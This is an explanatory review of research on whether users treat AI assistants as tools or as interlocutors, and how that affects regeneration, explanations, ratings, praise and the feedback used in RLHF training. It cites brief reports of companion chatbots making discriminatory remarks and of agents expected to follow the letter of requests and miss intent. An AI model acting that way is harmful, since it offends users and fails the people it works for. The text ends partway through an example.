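# Tool framing and interlocutor framing in how users correct AI assistants

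## The two framings and the ways users correct an assistant

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or a coding agent, that answers requests written in ordinary language. When an assistant makes a mistake, users complain, rephrase the request, press a button or give up. Developers record some of these responses and train later models on them. How a user responds to a mistake may depend on whether they see the assistant as a tool to operate or as someone to talk to.

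Suppose two tenants ask an assistant to summarise a lease, and the summary leaves out the fee for ending it early. One tenant presses "regenerate", which replaces the answer with a new one, and the new summary includes the fee. The other writes back that the fee matters because she may have to move in the spring, and that a summary for a tenant should always include what it costs to leave. Both have corrected the same error, but the button press records only that someone wanted a different answer, while the written reply gives a reason that could apply to other leases and other readers. The tenants may have responded differently because they see the assistant differently, or because one of them was in a hurry.

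### Tool framing and interlocutor framing

A framing is what a user takes the assistant to be while using it. In tool framing, the user treats the assistant as an instrument and holds themselves or its maker responsible for its output. In interlocutor framing, the user treats the assistant as someone who understands what is said to it. The user may see it as a learner to teach, a colleague who shares the work, a companion, or a character playing a part.

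Several of these variants appear in *User-Driven Value Alignment* (2024), an interview study of 20 heavy users of companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, all of whom had publicly complained about discriminatory remarks by their AI companions. The interviewees explained the remarks in three ways. Seventeen described the companion as a machine running on data and algorithms, all 20 as a baby that picks up what people teach it, and 11 as a "cosplayer" acting out a preset role. Most interviewees therefore held more than one view.

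The character variant fits the definition awkwardly. Users who saw the assistant as a cosplayer thought it did not really understand the offensive lines it spoke. Yet some stepped outside the story with a bracketed note marked "out of character" and asked it to stop. They were addressing the performer behind the part and expected that performer to understand.

### Where the distinction comes from

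The argument over tools and agents predates language models. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, Shneiderman and Maes (1997) debated how much of a task people should hand over to software. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, defended direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces in which the user points at visible objects, sees the effect of each action immediately and can reverse it. His central concern was responsibility. He argued that people who can see and control what a program does are willing to answer for the result, and that presenting a program as a person weakens that willingness.

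Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, replied that people had too much to keep track of and would have to delegate. One of her group's agents sold second-hand goods. The owner of a CD could set an opening price of $12, a floor of $9 and a deadline two months away, and leave the haggling to the agent. She compared this to leaving a car with a mechanic, where the owner does not mind giving up control over the details as long as the job gets done.

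A note by Shneiderman, printed beside the debate, shows how someone using tool framing assigns responsibility for a fault. Alan Wexelblat had photographed the event with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and nearly all the pictures came out blurred. Shneiderman held himself responsible for poor instructions, Wexelblat as the direct user, and perhaps the manufacturer for a design that gave no useful feedback, but he assigned no responsibility to the camera itself.

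Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less than the title of their debate suggests. Maes called agents and direct manipulation complementary, and *DirectGPT* (2023), which presents a direct manipulation interface for language models, takes the same position. Shneiderman judged in 1997 that natural-language interaction had not been a success, but it has since become one with chat assistants. The debate was about how to design software, and neither speaker offered data on how people correct it.

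In the same decade, Byron Reeves, Clifford Nass and others developed the idea that "computers are social actors", meaning that people apply the rules of human interaction to machines that show social cues, such as language, a voice or a job that humans used to do. A questioner at the 1997 debate brought up this research, saying that once a computer talks, nobody can stop people from anthropomorphising it. In the best-known experiments, participants were polite to a computer but firmly denied doing so. This complicates every later study of framing, because people's account of how they see a machine can contradict how they treat it.

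### What framing has to be kept apart from

How a user frames an assistant does not follow from what the assistant is. Margaryan (2025) argues in *AI is not an agent* that AI is a tool, because an agent acts with forethought, intention and self-reflection and machines currently do not. On this view, people who talk about human-machine collaboration credit software with an agency it lacks. A user could accept this argument and still reason with an assistant as if it were a person. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Digital Companionship*, for which they interviewed 30 frequent users of ChatGPT and Replika. Many felt real intimacy with a chatbot while denying that it had "real" human qualities, which the researchers call bounded personhood. Most of the interviewees, including those who used ChatGPT for work, said "please" and "thank you" during tasks.

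Human-like design does not determine the framing either. Maes pointed out in 1997 that most software agents had no face or personality and did not converse. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 202 people, who ranked 16 roles for their chatbot, with 16 as the highest rank. ChatGPT users ranked "tool" at 14.0 on average and "friend" at 7.2. Users of Replika, which its maker sells as a companion with a customisable avatar, ranked "friend" at 13.0 and "tool" at 7.8. Either design and marketing matter or the products attract different people; the Replika users had less education, lower incomes and higher depression scores. Yet Replika users ranked "assistant" at 10.0 on average, and about a third of the ChatGPT users interviewed had found some emotional support in a product they had started using for work.

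Trust is a third factor, and it varies independently. Replika users reported more affective trust, the kind that lets a person admit their worst mistakes, than ChatGPT users did (means of 5.74 and 4.03). The groups were nearly equal on cognitive trust, which concerns whether the advice is good (4.56 and 4.49). *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split from a classroom experiment that placed an AI participant in 17 student teams for five weekly sessions. In some teams the AI challenged quick agreement, and in others it drew out quiet members. Students referred to the second, supportive version as a teammate more often but rated it less helpful in every session. A low helpfulness rating is therefore poor evidence that the rater sees the AI as a tool.

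### How researchers find out which framing a user holds

Nobody can observe a framing directly. Researchers ask users about it, assign it to them, or infer it from their language.

The simplest way to find out which framing users hold is to ask them. Manoli and colleagues used items of the form "I treat ChatGPT as a friend" or "as a tool". *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), a study of software developers working with the coding tool Cursor, asked them how far they had viewed it as a reference guide, a collaborator, a colleague, a coach and five other things. The wording of the question included the phrase "the AI tool", which may have influenced the answers. Because the question was asked only once, after the session, it could not detect whether developers changed their minds partway through.

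*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops longer questionnaires that measure how cooperative an AI seems and how much it seems like a teammate. In one test, people checked facts with four versions of a chatbot, ranging from a helpful one to one that failed at the task, to see whether the scores would differ. That sensitivity is only partly useful for studying framing, because a teammate score that falls when the chatbot performs badly measures the user's judgment of its performance as well as the user's framing.

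Researchers who assign a framing can draw conclusions about its effects, provided that participants adopt it. In the experiment by Nixon and colleagues, the agent's assigned role changed its behavior, so differences between the teams could have come from that behavior as easily as from how students saw the agent. A cleaner test of framing would give everyone the same assistant and change only the label.

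The last method infers framing from people's words. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and analysed 11,790 answers given between May 2023 and August 2024. Tools and brains were the most common images, at 10% each. Assistants made up 8%, children 4%, teachers 3% and friends 2%. To score how human each metaphor made AI sound, the researchers used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". This method avoids asking people directly how human they think AI is. The study notes that people's answers to that question often don't match their behaviour. But a metaphor for how AI works in general doesn't directly show what a person takes an assistant to be while using it, and the survey recorded no corrections.

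### Framing shifts

Cheng and colleagues found that the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period, while competence scores fell by 8%. They recruited about a thousand new people each month, so they could measure change across the population but not whether any individual changed.

Interviews give some idea of how individuals switch framings. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Social Life Spaces*, had 24 people talk with an AI character who worked as a chef. For some of them, the chef had a simulated daily life that they could watch on a screen. One participant (P10) reported usually treating AI systems as equals, and even writing encouraging prompts, until something went badly wrong, as when the DeepSeek model wrote code that did not run: "When it fails badly, I immediately switch to 'boss mode'." In this account, the user's signal changes along with the framing,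 from encouragement to orders. However, this is one person's recollection, from a study of perceived equality that did not examine corrections. "Boss mode" is also ambiguous, because a boss gives orders to somebody. The participant may have switched from treating the AI as an equal to treating it as a subordinate, without adopting tool framing.

The same study shows that a description can be enough to change how people label an assistant. Of the eight people who talked to a chef with no life of its own, two called it a partner or friend. After the researchers described the simulated world to them, four did.

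Users' expertise may also affect which framing they adopt. Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025), in *From Correctness to Collaboration*, compared two kinds of text at a large technology company. Professional engineers had written 91 files of standing rules for a coding agent, many of them detailed and strict. Users of a separate prototyping product, some with hardly any coding experience, wrote prompts such as "You are the best UI designer". The researchers suggest that people who feel less knowledgeable than the agent look for a partner or tutor, while people who feel more knowledgeable treat it as a tool or at best a junior partner. They call the choice between tool and partner "a fluid construct". The comparison supports this plausible idea only loosely, because the two groups used different products for different work, and the researchers did not measure how expert users felt or follow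 any individual from one stance to the other. Telling a model that it is a great designer can also be a prompting trick, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it may be a workaround for people who cannot spell out what they want.

Longer use can have the opposite effect to P10's failures. In *Actor's Note* (2026), actors kept character journals with the help of AI-generated questions, and many who first saw the AI as a tool came to see it as a collaborator as the questions proved relevant. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), a study of AI help with problem solving, many users saw the AI as a reliable instrument rather than a partner, and the study concludes that framing depends on context. An experiment that sorts people into "tool users" and "interlocutor users" at the start will therefore have some of them in the wrong group by the end.

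### Four beliefs inside interlocutor framing

Seeing an assistant as "someone who understands" can involve several beliefs, and a user can hold one without the others. Four are relevant to correction: that the assistant understands reasons, will carry a lesson forward, can be wronged, and can be blamed. This division is a way of organising the evidence, not an established psychological theory, and the effects described below are predictions from it.

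Some evidence suggests that people can believe an AI can be wronged without believing it can be blamed, or the reverse. In the survey by Manoli and colleagues, Replika users rated their chatbot far more sentient than ChatGPT users did (5.43 against 2.14), and sentience is roughly what a being needs in order to be wronged. The groups did not differ reliably in their ratings of moral agency (5.04 against 4.77), the sense of right and wrong that would make blame appropriate. He and colleagues also cite four experiments by Pauketat and others, in which 2,702 participants read about an imaginary assistant. The effects were small, but thinking of the assistant as sentient did more to raise moral consideration, while thinking of it as autonomous did more to raise a sense of threat.

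Users who believe the assistant understands reasons have cause to add a description of what they value and why to the bare instruction about what to do now. One interviewee in *User-Driven Value Alignment* tried to explain to an AI companion why its remark was wrong, "just like teaching a naughty child." For users without this belief, regenerating the response is the sensible choice.

Users probably put more work into a correction that brings no immediate benefit, such as explaining a mistake after the task is finished, if they expect the lesson to last. The engineers whom Dong and colleagues interviewed expected junior developers to learn from feedback but expected agents not to. Some engineers at the same company had dealt with this by ordering the agent to update a "lessons learned" file after every task or error. Users who frame an assistant as a tool can still expect lessons to last,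 as long as they know where the lessons are stored.

If users think the assistant can be wronged, they will probably rate and reproach it more gently, and some controls may feel cruel to them. Companion apps have a "backtrack" function that erases part of a conversation. One interviewee, who wrote love letters to her AI companion, compared using it to making a boyfriend forget months of shared memories because of one infuriating remark. Another interviewee softened a rebuke by saying, "I know you feel wronged, but you can't talk like that."

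Whom users blame probably affects where they complain. Interviewees who thought of a machine blamed training data, flawed design or the developers, and a user who blames these has reason to send in a report. Those who thought of a baby often blamed other users for corrupting it. A user who blames the assistant itself has reason to scold it. Blame may also affect error checking, because a user who thinks the assistant answers for its own work has less reason to check it. This applies Shneiderman's worry about responsibility to a single user.

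The four beliefs predict very little about how people choose between two responses. A person picking the better of two texts isn't explicitly teaching anything, need not hurt anyone's feelings, and may never have talked with the assistant.

### Oversight signals and how training uses them

An oversight signal is anything a user does that tells the assistant or its developer that the assistant's behaviour was right or wrong. These signals differ in how much information they leave behind.

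| Signal | What the user does | What a developer can record |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Rewords, edits, regenerates or changes settings | The old and new outputs, and a reason if the user gave one |
| Praise and blame | Thanks, encourages or scolds the assistant | Words whose target may be unclear |
| Explicit rating | Gives a score, star or thumbs-up or thumbs-down | A value attached to one response |
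| Implicit feedback | Carries on, repeats the question or leaves | Behaviour that someone must interpret |
| Error checking | Tests or verifies the output | Often nothing, unless a correction follows |
| Preference data | Chooses between two or more responses | Which response won |

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers on how machines learn from human feedback and found a wide range of methods. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats several of them as choices a person makes from a set of options. In a rating, the person picks a number for one piece of behaviour. In a comparison, they pick one of two behaviours, and in a correction, they pick a change to what the system did. The scheme assumes that people choose in order to show which behaviour is better, which is not true of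 a user who gives four stars to spare the assistant's feelings.

For language models, the most common form of feedback is pairwise comparison, used in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model that can already write fluent text produces two or more responses to the same prompt, and a person chooses the best one. That person is often an annotator, who is paid to compare or score responses, rather than an ordinary user. Developers collect many such choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate a response. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Because the reward model replaces human judges at this stage, any errors in its predictions of their preferences affect the training.

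Developers can also choose to use other signals in the process. An edited answer can serve as the preferred half of a pair, with the original as the rejected half, and thumbs-down ratings can help train a reward model. Pressing the thumbs-down button does not by itself retrain the model. An interviewee in *User-Driven Value Alignment* guessed that a single low rating might do little and that many might do more, which is about right if the company trains on ratings.

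Metz and colleagues note that feedback depends on the state of the person giving it, such as what they know and how tired they are, and that current RLHF systems often fail to model this context. Whether the person saw the assistant as a tool or an interlocutor is also part of that context.

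## Whether users regenerate, instruct or explain

Users can correct an assistant by regenerating its answer, by telling it what to do instead, or by explaining what they wanted and why. Users who see the assistant as an interlocutor often believe that it understands reasons and will apply the lesson later, so they are likely to explain more than other users.

The evidence for this prediction is indirect, because none of the studies below gave people the same assistant, changed only whether they saw it as a tool or an interlocutor, and recorded how they corrected it.

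### Seven ways of correcting an AI companion

*User-Driven Value Alignment*, the study of companion users who had complained about discriminatory remarks, comes closest to linking framing with correction. The researchers collected 77 detailed complaints that had drawn discussion on seven social media platforms, including Reddit, TikTok and Xiaohongshu. They also interviewed 20 people from six countries who had used companion apps for more than six months and spent at least five hours a week on them. The interviewees described how they had tried to correct a companion. They tried again while thinking aloud, first with the companion they had complained about and then with a new one that seemed likely to offend.

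Interviewees explained the remarks as the output of a machine, the behaviour of a baby or the performance of a cosplayer. The researchers sorted what people did into seven strategies and matched each strategy to one of these three explanations.

| Matching view | Strategy | What the user does | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Backtrack, regenerate or rewrite | Erases part of the conversation, asks for a new reply or writes the reply personally | 11 |
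| Machine | Give low scores | Clicks "dislike" or gives one star, sometimes with reasons | 9 |
| Baby | Reason and preach | Explains why the remark was wrong, like a teacher or parent | 11 |
| Baby | Gentle persuasion | Speaks kindly and appeals to feelings | 6 |
| Baby | Express anger | Scolds the companion to get an apology | 7 |
| Cosplayer | Change the character's settings | Edits its personality, backstory or sample dialogue | 8 |
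| Cosplayer | Step outside the role | Adds an "out of character" note or hints at a change of heart | 4 |

Of the 11 people in the top row, six erased part of a conversation and six regenerated or rewrote a reply; one did both. The researchers give no total for the bottom row, so the figure there is the number of people they quote.

The matching makes sense because the fault has a different source in each view. If the source is the role, such as a "playboy" or a "domineering CEO" that someone has set up, the obvious remedy is to edit the role.

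The study's lists of participants fit this account closely. The 17 people who described their companion as a machine are the same 17 who erased, regenerated, rewrote or gave low scores, and the other three did neither. If three of the 20 had avoided these controls at random, the chance of this exact match would be one in 1,140. All ten people who changed a character's settings or stepped outside the role held the cosplayer view, and only one other person held it.

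However, the researchers identified users' views and strategies from the same interviews. Someone explaining why they pressed "regenerate" will naturally talk about software, which the researchers may have counted as seeing the assistant as a machine. The interviews also can't show whether a view led to a strategy or grew out of using it.

All 20 interviewees held the baby view, and all 20 reasoned with, coaxed or scolded a companion at some point, so there is no one without the view to compare them with. Seventeen also held the machine view, so the typical interviewee both argued and pressed buttons. The researchers warn that one person may see different companions differently, and that people's strategies do not always match their views.

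Some interviewees used technical controls mainly to teach the companion. One regenerated replies several times because "you must allow the AI to correct its mistakes". Another rewrote replies to give the companion good examples to imitate. A third gave low scores because they believed the companion learned from all its users, so good users could improve it for the rest. A developer who finds a regeneration or a one-star score in a log therefore can't conclude that the user saw the assistant as a tool.

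Reluctance to backtrack can also depend on the product. One interviewee said that starting a new conversation with GPT-4 made little difference, but that erasing conversations with an AI companion was very sad. Although the two operations are much the same, this person could start over more easily to correct GPT-4 than to correct the companion.

Interviewees generally thought that explaining and gentle persuasion worked better in the long run than buttons. One said that if you backtrack without educating the companion, you will have to backtrack again. Another said that teaching a companion takes patience, like raising a child. These are impressions, since the study did not measure how long any correction lasted. One person argued with a companion for several hours and ended up exhausted, with nothing changed.

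One interviewee's experience suggests why explanations might appear to have lasting effects. Over many gentle conversations, her companion had become less likely to say discriminatory things, but the remarks came back when she talked to the same companion from a new account. The simplest interpretation is that the model had not changed, but in her original account it still read the earlier conversations before each reply. Backtracking deletes that text, including any lesson in it. Within one user's account, an explanation could therefore have a longer-lasting effect than a regeneration, even if the companion had not learned as a child would.

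The sample also limits how far the findings apply to other assistants. Everyone in it used products designed to resemble people heavily and had cared enough about a remark to complain in public, so it leaves out users who ignored the remark and closed the app. The mistakes were also moral ones, which users may be more likely to explain than a missing fee in a lease summary.

### When a description is worth more than an instruction

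People can have good reason to explain things to an assistant without thinking of it as a person. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) conclude that whether a helpful speaker should give an instruction or a description depends on how long the listener will act without further help.

Their setting has nine kinds of mushroom, one for each combination of three colours and three textures. A mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its features. Green adds 2 and blue subtracts 2, spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1, and red and solid are worth 0. The listener picks one mushroom from a patch of three different ones. Only the speaker knows what the features are worth, and the speaker can send one message. An instruction names a mushroom, as in "take the spotted red one". A description gives the value of a single feature, as in "green is worth 2".

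The speaker first considers the patch that both can see. The *present utility* of a message is the value the listener can expect to get from that patch after hearing it. This is each mushroom's value multiplied by the probability that the listener will now pick it, added up over the patch.

The speaker then considers patches the listener may visit later. Nobody knows what will grow there, so the *future utility* of a message is its average value over all 84 possible patches. Instructions score low on this measure because a given kind of mushroom appears in only a third of patches, and a listener who takes the words literally picks at random when it is missing. "Take the spotted red one" has a value of 1 in a patch where that mushroom grows, but averages only 0.25 over all patches. "Green is worth 2" averages about 1.3, even though it doesn't help in a patch without green mushrooms.

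Finally, the speaker weighs the present against the future:

utility = (1/H) × present utility + (1 − 1/H) × future utility

The horizon, H, is the number of choices the listener will make based on the message, including the current one. If H is 1, the speaker is supervising closely and only the current patch matters. As H grows, the current patch matters less.

Suppose an instruction is worth 2 now and 0.3 in each later case, while a description is worth 1.2 now and 1.0 in each later case. Choosing the description loses 0.8 now and gains 0.7 in each later case, so it is better when 0.7 × (H − 1) is greater than 0.8, or when H exceeds about 2.1. Since H counts whole choices, the description is better when there are three or more.

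| H | Utility of the instruction | Utility of the description | Chance that the speaker gives the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 92% |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.10 | 54% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 1.07 | 35% |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.02 | 16% |

The last column accounts for the fact that real speakers do not always choose the better message. In the model, the probability of choosing a message is proportional to exp(β × utility), so a speaker with a higher β chooses the better message more often. The table uses β = 3, as Sumers and colleagues did for their human data, and assumes that only these two messages are available. When the utilities are close, as they are at H = 2, the speaker picks almost at random.

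The point at which descriptions become more useful than instructions depends on the task. When Sumers and colleagues put more mushrooms in each patch, instructions became more useful, because naming a mushroom always singles it out, while naming one feature often leaves several that fit. By the same reasoning, a user who wants one sentence changed in a long document should do best by pointing to it.

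### How people advised mushroom tourists

To test whether people behave like the model, the researchers recruited 119 participants online to act as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. After the researchers excluded those who failed comprehension or attention checks, 99 remained, and each advised 28 tourists, for a total of 2,772 messages. The guide could see the first patch on a tourist's route. The tourist would then visit zero, one or three more patches alone, so H was 1, 2 or 4. Guides built their messages from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions. They never learned how a tourist had fared, so they couldn't adjust by trial and error.

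Guides preferred instructions when the tourist was visiting only one patch and descriptions when there were more. Most of the change came as soon as the tourist had a single patch to visit alone. Going from two patches to four made a much smaller difference that was barely statistically significant. Guides gave 1,203 instructions and 1,569 descriptions. Almost all of them used both, 96 of the 99 according to the main text or 93 according to the appendix, which counts three who only instructed and three who only described.

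Every guide met all three kinds of itinerary, so differences in personality or skill between guides cannot explain the shift. The experiment gives good evidence that people explain more when they expect the listener to act alone. It did not test framing, since all the listeners were imaginary human tourists, and none had made a mistake for the guide to correct. The button labels may also have contributed to the result. Guides chose between "Instruct Them" and "Teach Them", and teaching suggests a pupil who will later manage alone.

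The second half of the study is about what a listener can learn from a speaker's choice of wording. Suppose that the spotted red mushroom is the best in a patch. "Take the spotted red one" and "spotted is worth 1" both lead a literal listener to that mushroom. A more thoughtful listener can ask which values, and which horizon, would have led a guide to say it that way. The instruction suggests that the guide was thinking about this patch, so the listener learns little more than that the spotted red mushroom is better than the other two. The description suggests that the guide was thinking ahead, so spots are probably valuable in general. It also suggests that the features the guide left out have less extreme values, because a guide would normally mention whatever is most useful.

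The researchers programmed listeners of both kinds and gave them the participants' messages. A literal listener would earn 0.79 on average in an unknown patch, where always picking the best mushroom would earn 1.75. A listener that inferred the horizon and the values together would earn 0.94. Listeners that assumed every guide had the same horizon would earn less, 0.83 with H fixed at 1 and 0.91 with H fixed at 4.

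All the improvement came from instructions, which gained 0.42 each on average. On descriptions, the inferring listener did slightly worse than the literal one. It allowed for guides who exaggerate, for example by saying "spotted is worth 2" when the true value is 1 to steer a tourist more firmly, but the participants nearly always told the truth.

The inference only works if a speaker's wording reflects how far ahead they are thinking. A user who cares about the same things in every case might still give instructions without reasons, out of habit or because they doubt that a tool can use reasons. A listener making the inference would wrongly conclude that this user's wishes applied only to the current task. Developers who train on logged corrections face a similar ambiguity.

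### From assumed autonomy to framing

In the mushroom experiment, people described more when they expected a listener to make more decisions alone. Interlocutor framing may lead users to expect this of an assistant, because understanding and memory let a person apply a lesson later without help. If so, users with interlocutor framing should explain their corrections more often than users with tool framing, who will tend to regenerate or instruct.

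This argument has a weak point, because framing doesn't always predict the horizon. A user who thinks of an assistant as a colleague may still check every sentence, in which case H is 1 and an instruction is enough. H can also be large when a user thinks of a coding agent as a machine but leaves it running overnight.

In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how people brief an AI that will work alone for hours or days. They asked 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, to write up a project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI. Participants gave the human goals and room to explore, which the researchers compare to a compass. They gave the AI exhaustive step-by-step instructions that left little room for deviation, which the researchers compare to railway tracks. Expected autonomy alone would not explain this difference, since it should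 have led participants to describe goals in both versions and leave the recipient to work out the rest.

Participants gave the AI so many instructions because they doubted its judgment. They expected it to follow the letter of a request, miss the intent behind it and carry on when it should have stopped. One participant expected an AI to "steamroll right ahead" and wondered how to make it pause. In the earlier numerical example, if the user expects the assistant to misapply a reason, and the description is therefore worth 0.2 in later cases instead of 1.0, the instruction is the better choice at every horizon. A description is the better choice only if the user believes both that the assistant will act alone and that it can make sensible use of a reason.

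The study also shows a limit of the mushroom model, which allows a speaker only one short message. A professional writing a brief can add as many instructions as they like, and a long enough list covers much of what a description would. One participant's brief for the AI contained everything in the human version, including the explanation, plus a separate note requiring daily check-ins and forbidding assumptions. Participants also gave the AI more background material than they would give a colleague, because they regarded a colleague's attention as scarce.

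People sometimes explain things to each other for reasons other than to convey information. Petridis and colleagues found that briefs for human colleagues used supportive language and open questions to give the colleague a sense of ownership. Participants liked not having to motivate or persuade an AI, though they also wanted it to question unclear goals and push back. If users see an assistant as someone they can persuade, some of their explanations may be attempts to do so. The mushroom model leaves this out because it assumes that speakers care only about the listener's score.

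All 16 participants compared a human with an AI, and they wrote the briefs without running them. The study therefore shows how people's assumptions about a listener change their instructions, but it does not compare people who see an AI as a tool with people who see the same AI as a colleague. The instructions from those two groups would probably differ less than instructions written for an AI and for an actual colleague.

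### Tool users who write lasting rules

The standing rules that software engineers keep for coding agents are hard to explain if tool framing leads people to correct one output at a time. In the study by Dong and colleagues, one engineer said that AI was "more of a tool" and would not trust it to think a problem through unless the user had done so first. Yet the 91 rule files from the same company contained roughly 1,300 rules, all meant for future tasks.

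The care engineers take over an agent's instruction file is better explained by how long the instructions stay in use than by framing. The agent reads the file at the start of every task, so one sentence can affect hundreds of decisions and is worth writing carefully, whatever the engineer thinks the agent is. Low expectations may even be part of the motive, because an engineer who does not expect the agent to pick up the team's habits has to write them down.

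Many of the rules are also hard to classify as instructions or descriptions. "Make the smallest possible code change, then run tests" tells the agent what to do, like an instruction, but it applies to every task, like a description. Sumers and colleagues do not account for such messages, because each of their instructions names a single mushroom. A general rule can serve a user well for a long time without a stated reason, but it may fail in a situation the user did not foresee, where a reason would have helped.

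Some rules do give reasons. One file's rule was to write code as if somebody else would have to maintain it, with a note that "your future self" counts as somebody else. Another file called for a particular programming technique "to prevent memory leaks". One engineer strictly forbade the agent to begin messages with "Great" or "Certainly" and told it not to be conversational, but still gave it guidance meant to last.

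The files do not show how individual engineers framed their agents. Dong and colleagues analysed the rules separately from the interviews, so it is unknown whether the engineer who called AI a tool had written any. But this evidence fits the view that people explain or write rules when they can see that the guidance will last. If so, framing would matter most where users cannot see this. Someone chatting with an assistant may not know what it will remember tomorrow, and has little to judge by except a general impression of whether it is the kind of thing that learns.

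*Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of what keeps people from giving good feedback to conversational assistants, offers similar evidence. It recommends showing users how their feedback is used beyond the current turn, on the grounds that people are more likely to give high-quality feedback when they understand its use and see its benefit. This recommendation is based largely on what participants said. One complained that the model left no comments in return for theirs, and another imagined each comment opening a conversation with friends. These participants wanted a reply as well as a lasting effect, so if a product provided both, it would be hard to tell which had improved the feedback.

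### Habits from conversation and from search

Few users work out the value of a message before typing it, and many rely on habits formed elsewhere. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) watched people without AI expertise try to improve a chatbot by rewriting its prompt. The participants tried ideas as they occurred to them instead of testing systematically, and they generalised too quickly from what they saw. They also expected the chatbot to take instructions as a person would, which is part of an interlocutor framing, and this made their corrections less effective. Models then followed instructions much less reliably than current ones do, so the same habits probably do less harm now.

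Other users bring habits from search engines. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) studied people seeking help with unfamiliar software. One participant thought the assistant "works same as a search engine", and another typed in keywords from the task and needed several rounds of clarification to get a relevant answer. Only two of the 16 participants broke the task into steps in their prompts and got the output they wanted. Participants saw little use in the prompt-writing guidelines they were given, because rewording a request until something worked was faster. Users who correct an assistant this way rephrase their requests without explaining what was wrong with the earlier answers.

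More recent studies compare what people write to chatbots and to humans. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025), a study at Amazon, used a language model to score customers' messages on six qualities. Messages to human agents were 14.5% more polite and 5.3% more grammatical than messages to a chatbot, and used a slightly richer vocabulary. The two groups of messages did not differ reliably in how informative, clear or emotional they were.

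This counts against the idea that people leave things out when they think a machine is reading, but only for one kind of message. Zhang and Yu examined customers' initial requests, which come before any correction, and their measure of informativeness concerns details that help resolve a problem. A customer could give an order number and a date without saying what they value. The researchers also did not randomly assign customers to a human or a chatbot, so the two groups may have had different problems.

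Participants in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) who had worked with both a human and a chatbot described a similar change in tone. One called working with the chatbot "very transactional", and another said they had "interrogated it more harshly". With a human partner, they said they took more care to hear the other person's opinions and avoided imposing restrictions. One participant reported being stricter and more detailed with the chatbot, much like the professionals who wrote longer briefs for an AI. Only a handful of people gave these accounts, all from memory, and they described their manners and level of detail more than whether they gave reasons.

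One experiment, *From Use to Oversight* (2026), did try to change how users thought about a single AI writing assistant. It primed them with either a functional mental model, which concerns what a system does and how to use it, or a structural one, which concerns how it works inside. The researchers then classified 315 written instructions by whether they asked for a change of tone or style, spelled out the writer's qualifications, or dealt with the structure of the text. None of the three was reliably more common in either group. How useful participants found the box for written instructions seemed to depend mainly on their writing style and how they liked to prompt.

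This result should lower expectations that a short introduction to an assistant will change how people instruct it. It is weaker evidence about tool and interlocutor framing, because someone can know how an assistant works internally and still talk to it like a colleague, and because the three categories do not record whether a user explained a correction.

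## Praise and punishment as information or as reward

Users often tell an assistant that it did well or badly without giving a reason. The tenant with the lease summary might type only "perfect" or "useless". She may mean the word as information about what a good summary contains. She may also mean it as a reward or punishment, expecting the assistant to try to earn praise and avoid scolding. The two purposes call for different patterns of praise, and a learner built for one can make serious mistakes when the teacher intends the other.

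Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested whether people use feedback to reinforce behavior or to communicate. They begin with a two-year-old whose parents give him candy when he uses the toilet for the first time. If the parents mean the candy as reinforcement, the boy should learn that using the toilet gets him candy, but if they mean it as communication, he should conclude that he did the right thing.

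The participants in these experiments taught virtual dogs and a virtual child, none of which was labelled as an AI. The experiments therefore show how people give praise and punishment, but they do not compare tool framing with interlocutor framing.

### Two models of a learner

In both models, a learner moves through a series of states. In each state s it takes an action a, and the teacher responds with feedback f, a number from −1 for the harshest punishment to +1 for the largest reward. A policy, π, is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The teacher wants the learner to acquire a target policy, π*.

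A reward-maximising learner treats feedback as a quantity to collect. It values an action by the feedback that follows immediately plus the feedback it can expect afterwards if it acts as profitably as possible:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = fₜ + max over π of E[γfₜ₊₁ + γ²fₜ₊₂ + …]

E stands for the expected value. The discount, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later feedback count for less. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps later counts as 0.81. In every state, the learner takes the action with the highest Q.

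An action-signalling learner treats feedback as evidence about the target policy. It starts with a probability for each policy the teacher might have in mind and updates these probabilities after every response:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₀ | s₀, a₀, π*) × … × P(fₜ | sₜ, aₜ, π*)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Each factor after the first is the probability that a teacher with that target would have responded to that action in that way. The learner then takes the action that is most likely to be correct:

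chosen action in s = the a with the largest Σ P(a | π*, s) × P(π* | history)

The sum runs over all candidate policies, and P(a | π*, s) is 1 if the policy prescribes that action and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a dog on a path can walk towards the house or away from it and considers both equally likely to be right. It assumes that its owner praises nine in ten correct steps and one in ten wrong ones. One "good dog" for a step towards the house raises the probability that this is the right direction from 50% to 90%, and a second raises it to about 99%. The dog learns almost nothing from further praise, whereas a reward-maximising dog gains as much from the hundredth "good dog" as from the first.

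### How rewarding progress can prevent arrival

An owner who wants a dog to come home might give +1 for each step towards the house, including the step through the door, and −0.5 for each step back. Suppose the dog is two steps away and the discount factor is 0.9. Walking straight in is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and then the rewards stop.

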